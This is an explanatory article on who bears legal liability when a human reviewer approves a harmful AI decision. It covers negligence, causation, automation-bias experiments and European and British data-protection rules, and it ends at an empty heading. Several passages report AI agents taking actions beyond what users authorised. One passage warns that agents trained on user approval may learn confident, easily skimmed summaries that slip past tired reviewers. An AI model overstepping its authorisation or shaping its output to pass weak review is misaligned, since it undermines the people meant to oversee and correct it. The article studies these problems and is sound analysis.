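# Legal liability of human reviewers who approve harmful AI actions

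## Who can be held liable when a person approves an AI decision?

Human review is a common safeguard in systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions affecting people. For example, a doctor may confirm a diagnosis proposed by software, a driver may supervise a self-driving car, or a bank employee may release a payment cleared by an algorithm. When the result harms someone, a court has to decide how to divide the fault among the reviewer, the reviewer's employer and the company that built the system. Few such cases have reached judgment, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules about carelessness, employment and defective goods. The outcome affects safety as well as compensation, because a company that never pays for its system's mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

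An invented case introduces the parties. A private company administers a disability benefit, using software that reads claimants' files and recommends whether payments should continue. The software misreads a medical report and recommends stopping one woman's benefit. A caseworker, who has a few minutes for each file, clicks "approve". The payments stop, the woman can no longer afford her medication, and she ends up in hospital. The software company is the developer, the administrator is the deployer, the caseworker is the reviewer and the woman is the injured person. (The administrator is private because claims against public authorities follow partly different rules.)

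The caseworker approves each decision before it takes effect, which engineers and lawyers call being "in the loop". Reviewers who are "on the loop" watch a system that acts by itself and intervene when it goes wrong, so their fault, if any, lies in failing to act. Other reviewers only take advice, like a doctor who reads a program's suggestion and then makes the diagnosis. In practice these roles overlap, because software that formally advises a caseworker is in effect deciding the case if she accepts everything it recommends. Liability therefore depends in large part on whether the review is meaningful or nominal. It is meaningful if the reviewer can understand the output, disagree with it and change the result, and nominal if she lacks the time, information, skill or authority to do so.

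### The routes to compensation

The injured woman's main claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care towards someone. She has to prove four things: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant fell below the standard of care (the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person in that position), that this lapse caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss the law compensates. She could try this claim against the caseworker, who approved without opening the medical report; the administrator, who allowed a few minutes per file and perhaps never tested the software; and the developer, who sold a product that misreads ordinary medical reports. Whichever of them was careless owes the damages.

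*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains in detail how such rules apply to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal body, published this statement in July 2026. It does not bind any court and does not cover public authorities' use of AI. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer who advised the drafters, they expect courts to hold careless users of AI liable for foreseeable harm, and probably developers of narrowly targeted applications too. They think the developer of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee. The woman's claim against the developer is therefore much stronger if the company built a benefits tool than if the administrator connected a general chatbot to its files.

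American law has no equivalent statement yet. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved work on its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024 and scheduled a June 2026 meeting on a draft. Negligence law compensates bodily injury far more readily than lost money or distress, so the woman's case would be a good deal weaker without her hospital stay. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when an AI model behaves in ways that closely resemble serious human wrongdoing.

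Professional malpractice is negligence measured against the standards of a profession. In English law a professional has taken reasonable care if a reasonable body of the profession would have acted the same way, as Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) explains. The taskforce applies that test to AI and concludes that professionals could be negligent in how they use it or for not using it. The lapses in use, listed in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), include failing to investigate a system before relying on it, understand its limits or keep appropriate human oversight. A radiologist could also be negligent for not using a highly effective and affordable tool for finding tumours. The professional's insurer or employer normally pays any damages.

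Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. As Whittaker points out, an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. The administrator is vicariously liable only if the caseworker was at fault. If the caseworker took all the care her job allowed, the woman has no vicarious claim and must show that the administrator was itself careless, for instance in setting the time limits. English law closes part of this gap with duties that an organisation cannot delegate. A hospital trust owes such a duty to its patients, and Mills & Reeve report the drafters' view that the trust remains liable for a faulty diagnostic tool but may claim a contribution from the developer.

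Product liability is the most direct route to the developer, because the injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. Its reach depends on whether software counts as a product. Under the British Consumer Protection Act 1987, software alone probably does not, though the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the question. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states have until 9 December 2026 to write into national law, expressly treats software and AI systems as products, as *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) notes. The directive covers injury to people but not lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses, so the woman could claim for her illness but not for her missing payments.

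Europeans depend on national law for everything outside that directive. The European Commission formally withdrew a separate proposal on civil liability for AI in October 2025, and a year later members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Penalties that fall on the person

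Criminal charges, regulatory penalties and professional discipline are mainly meant to punish rather than compensate. Prosecutors usually have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as recklessness or gross negligence, and they can charge companies as well as people. Regulators tend to fine the organisation they supervise, which here means the administrator. Disciplinary bodies such as medical boards act against the individual licence holder, and can suspend a member for signing without checking even if no patient sues.

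A person can face criminal charges for an accident even when a poorly designed system contributed to it. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode, which removed safeguards without his knowledge and let helmsmen accidentally transfer steering between stations. The notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system across its destroyers.

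An employed reviewer faces little risk to her savings and a serious risk to her career or liberty. The caseworker may owe damages alongside her employer, but the woman's lawyers will pursue the company, which has assets and insurance. Someone on a caseworker's salary is close to judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay what a court awards. The employer could in principle try to recover the money from her, but it would get little and would alarm the rest of its staff. It cannot serve a prison sentence or lose a licence on her behalf, and it is the party most likely to dismiss her.

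### Dividing one loss among several parties

Courts often find more than one party at fault. Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for a single harm by percentage. Suppose the woman's losses total $100,000 and she ignored two letters inviting her to appeal. The court assigns 10% of the fault to her, 20% to the caseworker, 30% to the administrator and 40% to the developer. She recovers $90,000. The administrator owes $50,000 of that because it is liable for the caseworker's share as well as its own.

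Now suppose the court gives more weight to the caseworker's click and moves 30 percentage points from the developer to her.

| | First split | Who bears the loss | Second split | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured woman | 10% | $10,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| Caseworker (reviewer) | 20% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Administrator (deployer) | 30% | $50,000 | 30% | $80,000 |
| Developer | 40% | $40,000 | 10% | $10,000 |

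The caseworker pays nothing in either version. Blaming her shifts $30,000 of the cost from the developer to the administrator. The contract between the two companies may shift it again, since Whittaker notes that businesses in an AI supply chain mostly allocate risk this way.

These figures assume several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the woman can collect the whole $90,000 from either company, and the one that pays can claim a contribution from the other. The difference matters most when one company can't pay. If the developer goes bankrupt after the first split, the woman gets only $50,000 under several liability, but under joint and several liability she can collect the full $90,000 from the administrator. American states differ on which rule they apply. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model state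 bill for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would impose joint and several liability across the whole AI supply chain.

Courts divide liability by percentage only among parties whose conduct legally caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. That test can help a nominal reviewer avoid liability. If the medical report never appeared on the caseworker's screen, even a careful review would have ended in the same approval, so her haste did not cause the harm. English courts have relaxed the test where it would defeat deserving claims. In *Fairchild*, a case about the cancer mesothelioma, nobody could establish which of several exposures had made the claimant ill, and the House of Lords accepted that it was enough to prove a defendant had materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce's drafters see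 no reason why courts could not do the same for AI.

The developer's most ambitious argument is that it owes nothing because the caseworker's approval broke the chain of causation. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a defendant is usually liable only if no intervening act breaks that chain. The taskforce's drafters think a developer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its system, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. They think a developer could well be liable for harm the AI does autonomously, unless nobody could have foreseen it. According to Deka Chambers, they compare an autonomous AI to a child because courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain, even when the child acts deliberately.

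A hasty approval by an adult employee falls between those cases. Courts are most willing to find that the chain of causation was broken when someone made a free and informed choice that the defendant had no reason to expect. They are much less willing when the defendant should have foreseen the later mistake. A developer that sells software to offices handling hundreds of files a day can foresee that staff will approve them without careful review. Its claim to owe nothing is therefore weak if the review was nominal, but stronger if the reviewer studied the file and made an independent decision. If the causation argument fails, the court may still lower the developer's share of liability based on the same facts.

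### The moral crumple zone

People can blame the nearest human for reasons that have little to do with these doctrines. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator, who had limited control over an automated system, absorbs the responsibility for its failure, and the technology keeps its reputation. Elish, an anthropologist, studies how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal doctrine, but she argues that their perceptions may influence formal findings through news coverage and official accident reports.

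The idea grew out of aviation. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, studied American lawsuits over autopilots, which began in the 1950s. Liability stayed with pilots and airlines, rather than moving towards autopilot designers, even as autopilots took over more of the flying. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Guidance on autopilot design assumes that the pilot is ready to step in. After noticing a malfunction, the pilot has three seconds to begin correcting it while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second while manoeuvring or approaching to land.

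Courts could blame a pilot for leaving the autopilot off, and could clear its maker when a crew was said to have turned it off by accident. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulent wake of a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not having switched the autopilot on. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), after an airliner flew into a mountain, the claimant argued that the crew had turned off the autopilot by accident because its maker, Bendix, had left a switch unguarded. Bendix won because its manual warned of the danger, and the court treated that warning as a guard.

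Aviation lawyers whom Elish and Hwang consulted said that claimants rarely win against autopilot makers, though this is their impression and not based on a count of cases. One reason is that evidence of a malfunction seldom survives a crash. In one exception, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft manufacturer Piper on evidence that its autopilot had malfunctioned at the moment of disengagement. The early suits also typically named the airline as defendant, so employers faced the claims even though pilots were blamed, much as in the benefits example.

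Elish illustrates the cultural side of the pattern with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. American news reports led with the pilots' errors and mentioned only much further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish accepts that the pilots made a fatal mistake, but she objects to accounts that stop there, because years of automated flying had left the two junior pilots with little practice at the manual recovery the emergency required. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

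Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and both press coverage and lawsuits focused on the manufacturer's software. Elish gives two reasons: months of investigation had already assigned fault before the story became public, and the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong. Crootof and colleagues describe a later example, the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing at first blamed the pilots for two crashes that killed 346 people, but investigators then found a design flaw in the plane's flight-control software and learned that the company had misled the regulator about it. On this evidence, a reviewer is most exposed when she could see some of the problem and nobody has yet examined the system she was reviewing. The caseworker fits that description closely, since her name is on the approval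 and the developer's software is closed to outsiders.

Negligence law can produce the same result without the press being involved. Legal scholar Andrew Selbst, whose work features in VentureBeat's *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible?*, warns that the law may require more care than people working with AI can manage. Experiments on how well reviewers catch machine errors are directly relevant to this concern.

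### What the human is there to do

Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends partly on what her job was. Crootof and two other law professors complain that lawmakers rarely specify what a reviewer's job is. Lawmakers tend to add a person on the assumption that human strengths will make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, and they overlook the new problems that arise when people and machines work together. Crootof and her colleagues identify nine jobs that a human in the loop might be doing, often several at once.

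Some of these jobs concern the quality of the decision. The caseworker might correct the software's errors and biases or fit its output to unusual circumstances. She might also serve as a backup when the system breaks down, or keep it from acting too fast. Other jobs concern the person affected by the decision. The caseworker might give the woman reasons she can understand and contest, respect her dignity by ensuring that a human decides her case, or serve as an interface between her and the software. The remaining three jobs have little to do with either. The caseworker may be a "warm body" whose job the rules protect, a "stand-in" who shows that somebody did something about the risks of automation, or someone to hold accountable.

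Crootof and colleagues think a human may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. They also describe a cynical use of humans as "liability sponges", Elish and Hwang's term for people who take the lawsuits, professional sanctions and public anger over outcomes they could not affect.

Each job requires different powers. A caseworker who corrects errors must be able to reverse the software's recommendation. One who gives reasons must understand how the software reached its result, but doesn't need the power to change it. A liability sponge needs only to be present. Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to state which job they intend, or to make the companies that design and deploy these systems state it. Companies that refuse or misdescribe the role would face fines or a presumption of bad faith. Crootof and colleagues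 doubt that any designer would willingly admit to putting a person there to take the blame.

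## How often do human reviewers catch AI mistakes?

The caseworker who approved stopping the woman's benefit was negligent only if a reasonable caseworker, with the same screen and the same few minutes, would have noticed the misread medical report. Measurements of how often reviewers notice such errors could therefore help the caseworker's defence. They could also weaken the defences of the administrator and the developer, by showing that both should have expected such errors to get through.

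American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose ten more minutes on each file cost $5, and one file in a thousand hides an error that would cause a $100,000 loss unless the extra time revealed it. The expected loss is $100 a file, so skipping the check is negligent. But the administrator decides whether the caseworker gets those ten minutes.

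Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to AI and proposes treating a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the job around human attention. Htin adds that where a tool detects patterns no human eye can see, the burden of checking it approaches infinity, so the formula gives no workable standard for the reviewer. This is one lawyer's proposal, not settled law. How much the proposal helps a particular reviewer depends on what people can actually catch.

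### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

In a Chinese experiment published in 2023, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans. They read every scan twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI program's diagnosis and once without. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with the AI. They still made 290 errors with it, and in 132 of those (45.5%) a clinician who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. The researchers attributed these 132 errors to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

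The 45.5% is a share of the errors that remained, so it is weak evidence of how often clinicians deferred to the AI. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in roughly two-thirds of those. Clinicians working with the AI did better than either clinicians or the AI alone. In interviews afterwards, however, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them at all, so a reviewer's own account of how independently she checked may be poor evidence in court.

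The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated, and its 30% error rate was over three times that of the knee program.

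Reviewers trained to evaluate AI output can still miss its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half received unaltered advice and chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time. An employer that cites a training course in its defense would have to explain this result.

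Reviewers of written drafts also miss most planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether these were false statements or omissions. Outside medicine, *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's scores for videos of teaching. The experts caught 44% of planted errors overall and 55% of the largest ones, and wrongly objected to 10% of correct scores.

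Doctors may be more independent in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying the AI's assessments. The comparison does not measure how many of the AI's errors they caught.

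### Users who approve an agent's actions

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, often ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates do not prove that users were careless, because most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands.

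Anthropic commissioned a coding study in which 1,053 paid professional testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a session. Of these, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support making that checker the default, and the testers worked in an environment where an accident would have had no consequences for them. The checker did worse in the company's earlier evaluation, letting through 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic also warned then that the checker was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Even so, a developer that has published such figures will struggle to argue that it could not foresee a user approving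 a dangerous command.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action separately, and about 40% of the overreaching actions got through. Another group wrote standing rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never"), and about 60% got through. Most of their rules were "ask", and they tended to agree when the agent asked. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

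New users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A court deciding whether a user actually reviewed an action should therefore consider when the system consulted her, as well as how many times she clicked.

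### Why reviewers miss errors

Workload is the most visible cause of missed mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the approval was automatic, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the user trusted the system or accepted its risks.

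Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones because people's attention fades when a system is almost always right. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after its pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes while the automatic throttle malfunctioned. The difference in error frequency may partly explain why Yan's participants, who faced seven bad actions out of 18, did much better than Anthropic's testers, who faced one in a whole session.

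Skipping checks can be rational when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the 27 minutes needed to check a financial brief with the ten hours lost if an error goes undetected. On those figures, checking every line saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5%. The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. A caseworker has even less reason to check, because she spends the time and someone else suffers the loss.

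Reviewers sometimes lack the information to spot an error. Many approval prompts show a command but not its effects, so a request to run a setup script looks routine even though approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Explanations may not help. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports a randomised survey in which University of Michigan researchers showed clinicians how biased diagnostic models had reached their results. The explanations did not meaningfully offset the bias.

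*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent gradually wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to oversee the agent while doing their own work, and it produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. So they take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they do less of the underlying work, they become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983, observing that operators become less prepared to take over as machines become able to do more.

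Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which will weaken later reviews further. This is a position paper, and its evidence on lasting skill loss is early and partly self-reported. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the task is running.

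Finally, reviewers take a risk when they disagree with the software. Htin describes social workers who are blamed for ignoring the data if they override an algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Employers add to the pressure when they reward reviewers for closing more files. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

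Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, rotate between tasks, and be tested with planted errors to check their attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested another remedy on 72 physicians, who worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Some also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, produced with the help of three other AI models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

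Such remedies raise the standard a deployer can be expected to meet, and under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are already expected to stay alert to automation bias. But planting errors also creates a legal risk, because it leaves a record of how much the staff miss. An injured person's lawyers could use that record to show that the deployer knew its reviewers were missing errors.

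### Five hundred files a day

Suppose the benefit administrator's five caseworkers handle 500 files a day between them, which gives them just under five minutes for each. The software gets 1% of the files wrong, or five a day, and the caseworkers catch half of those errors. Over a 240-day year, their review would reduce the number of wrong decisions from 1,200 to 600, and their names would be on the remaining 600.

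The result depends heavily on the catch rate. The table applies rates from the experiments above to the same office. Those tasks were unlike benefits work, so the figures show a range rather than a forecast.

| Source of the catch rate | Errors caught | Wrong decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 1,200 |
| Testers approving an agent's commands | 13.6% | 1,037 |
| Physicians checking drafted messages | 25–33% | 800–900 |
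| Experts checking scores for teaching videos | 44% | 672 |
| Invented example | 50% | 600 |
| Clinicians reading knee scans | about 67% | about 400 |

False alarms make disagreeing with the software unattractive to caseworkers in an office like this. If they also objected to 10% of correct recommendations, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, they would raise about 50 unfounded objections a day alongside 2.5 sound ones. Their objections would be wrong 95% of the time, and their managers would soon notice.

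The administrator could predict that roughly 600 claimants would be harmed, though not which ones. That makes the harm foreseeable to the company in a way that no single error is to the person who misses it. The average catch rate doesn't determine whether the caseworker is liable, because the legal standard is reasonable care, and a court can find that a whole office was careless. But the rate does make it harder to single her out for a mistake that most of her colleagues would also have made.

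### Is weak review better than none?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can legitimise flawed systems. He says these rules assume, without testing, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can then adopt a poor algorithm by promising that somebody will check it, and avoid accountability for the harm that follows. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's argument at length.

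Wilson and colleagues extend the complaint to how companies and commentators describe AI. They use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for cases where the phrase "human in the loop" makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They also say the EU's withdrawn proposal on AI liability gave companies a legal incentive to claim human involvement, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role.

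A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was stronger and raised it when the AI was not. A knee-scan experiment was an exception. The program was slightly more accurate than the clinicians, but the two together were more accurate than either alone.

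Imperfect human review can still prevent harm. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition technology, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by the technology from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking those notes may be easier than the caseworker's job, because a garbled sentence is often visible on the page. But her office still spares 600 people a year a wrong decision, even though it catches only half of the errors.

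That reply compares the software with a reviewer to the same software without one. Green's argument suggests comparing the reviewed software to what the office did before buying it. If caseworkers deciding files alone had got 0.4% wrong, they would have made 480 wrong decisions a year, compared with 600 under the reviewed system. The reviewers would still be preventing harm every day, but the office would be more dangerous than before. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the administrator would have bought the software without the promise that a person would check it.

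## When does the law count a human sign-off as a real decision?

European data protection law gives the administrator a strong reason to promise that a person will check the software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Decisions based on health data, as disability decisions usually are, also need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

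Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the administrator can argue that it does not apply if a caseworker clicks "approve". Adding a click is much easier than complying. The argument also affects what the injured woman can recover, because Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach, including the financial losses that the EU's Product Liability Directive leaves out. That claim is normally against the organisation, not the employee who clicked.

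In 2019 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, summarised British and EU guidance that reviewers must not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. They must weigh it, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO added that they must be confident they won't be penalised for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

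### The credit score that counted as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

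The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU considered the article's three conditions. First, there must be a "decision". The GDPR doesn't define the term, and the judges thought it broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that the score itself is the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

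The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain how it reached the score, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it did not have the information. The applicant would then be unable to get the explanation they had a right to, and two companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

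The ruling therefore places duties on the company that makes the score. Article 22 prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies, and the company must give people meaningful information about the logic involved. If the company relies on a national law that authorises scoring, that law must provide for sound statistical methods, correction of inaccuracies and a right to human intervention.

The ruling's reach is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it. The CJEU examined the scoring stage, where no human was involved, and not what the lender's staff later did with OQ's application.

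A high rate of agreement with the software does not prove that a reviewer was careless if the software is usually right. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a court would need evidence of how they decided to approve its actions.

The ruling also fits developers that calculate scores themselves and pass them on, as SCHUFA did for lenders, better than those that sell software for the administrator to run on its own files. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a developer of the second kind has no influence over how the deployer processes personal data. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the GDPR's duties for that processing fall on the deployer alone. A company can therefore reduce its exposure under Article 22 by selling the scoring tool instead of the scores.

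### The British test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Companies may now automate many significant decisions openly if they provide those safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so the benefit administrator gains less from the change than an online lender would.

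The new law also defines the word that caused the trouble. A decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists five things that a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
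- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data on which the decision was based

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every person they decide about. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the human was involved. People who only designed the system or typed in the data don't count as reviewers. The caseworker who approved without opening the medical report fails the last criterion, whatever authority she had.

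Organisations often misjudge whether their own reviews count as human decisions. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports on employers that used automated tools to score job applicants. Most thought the tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's evidence indicated that many decisions were in fact solely automated. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager access to all their answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and rejects the reds after a glance. The red candidates therefore do not receive a human decision, although the green ones do.

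These tests determine whether the organisation complied with data protection law, not whether the reviewer was negligent. The hiring manager's and the caseworker's sign-offs are both nominal in the ICO's sense, but only the manager's looks like personal carelessness. The manager had the answers, the authority and the training, so the employer could blame the manager for not reading, though the manager might reply that the volume of applications made full review impossible. The caseworker could not have found the mistake because the screen never showed the medical report.

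The ICO earlier noted that many developers did not design or market their tools to make hiring decisions on their own. It now reports that employers use them to do so, and it expects developers to review their design and marketing. A developer that does not do this review will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen such use.

The guidance is not yet final. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and in November it still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. The final version will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

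### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22 as well, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision.

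The EU's member states were more cautious. An early compromise text appears to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and Article 22 applies in its existing form until they finish.

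Relaxing the ban would let companies automate openly and give them less reason to employ someone just to click "approve", a benefit that critics of the change could accept. Companies would still have some reason to do this, because the safeguards for automated decisions cost money and a human decision avoids them.

### What the AI Act asks of each party

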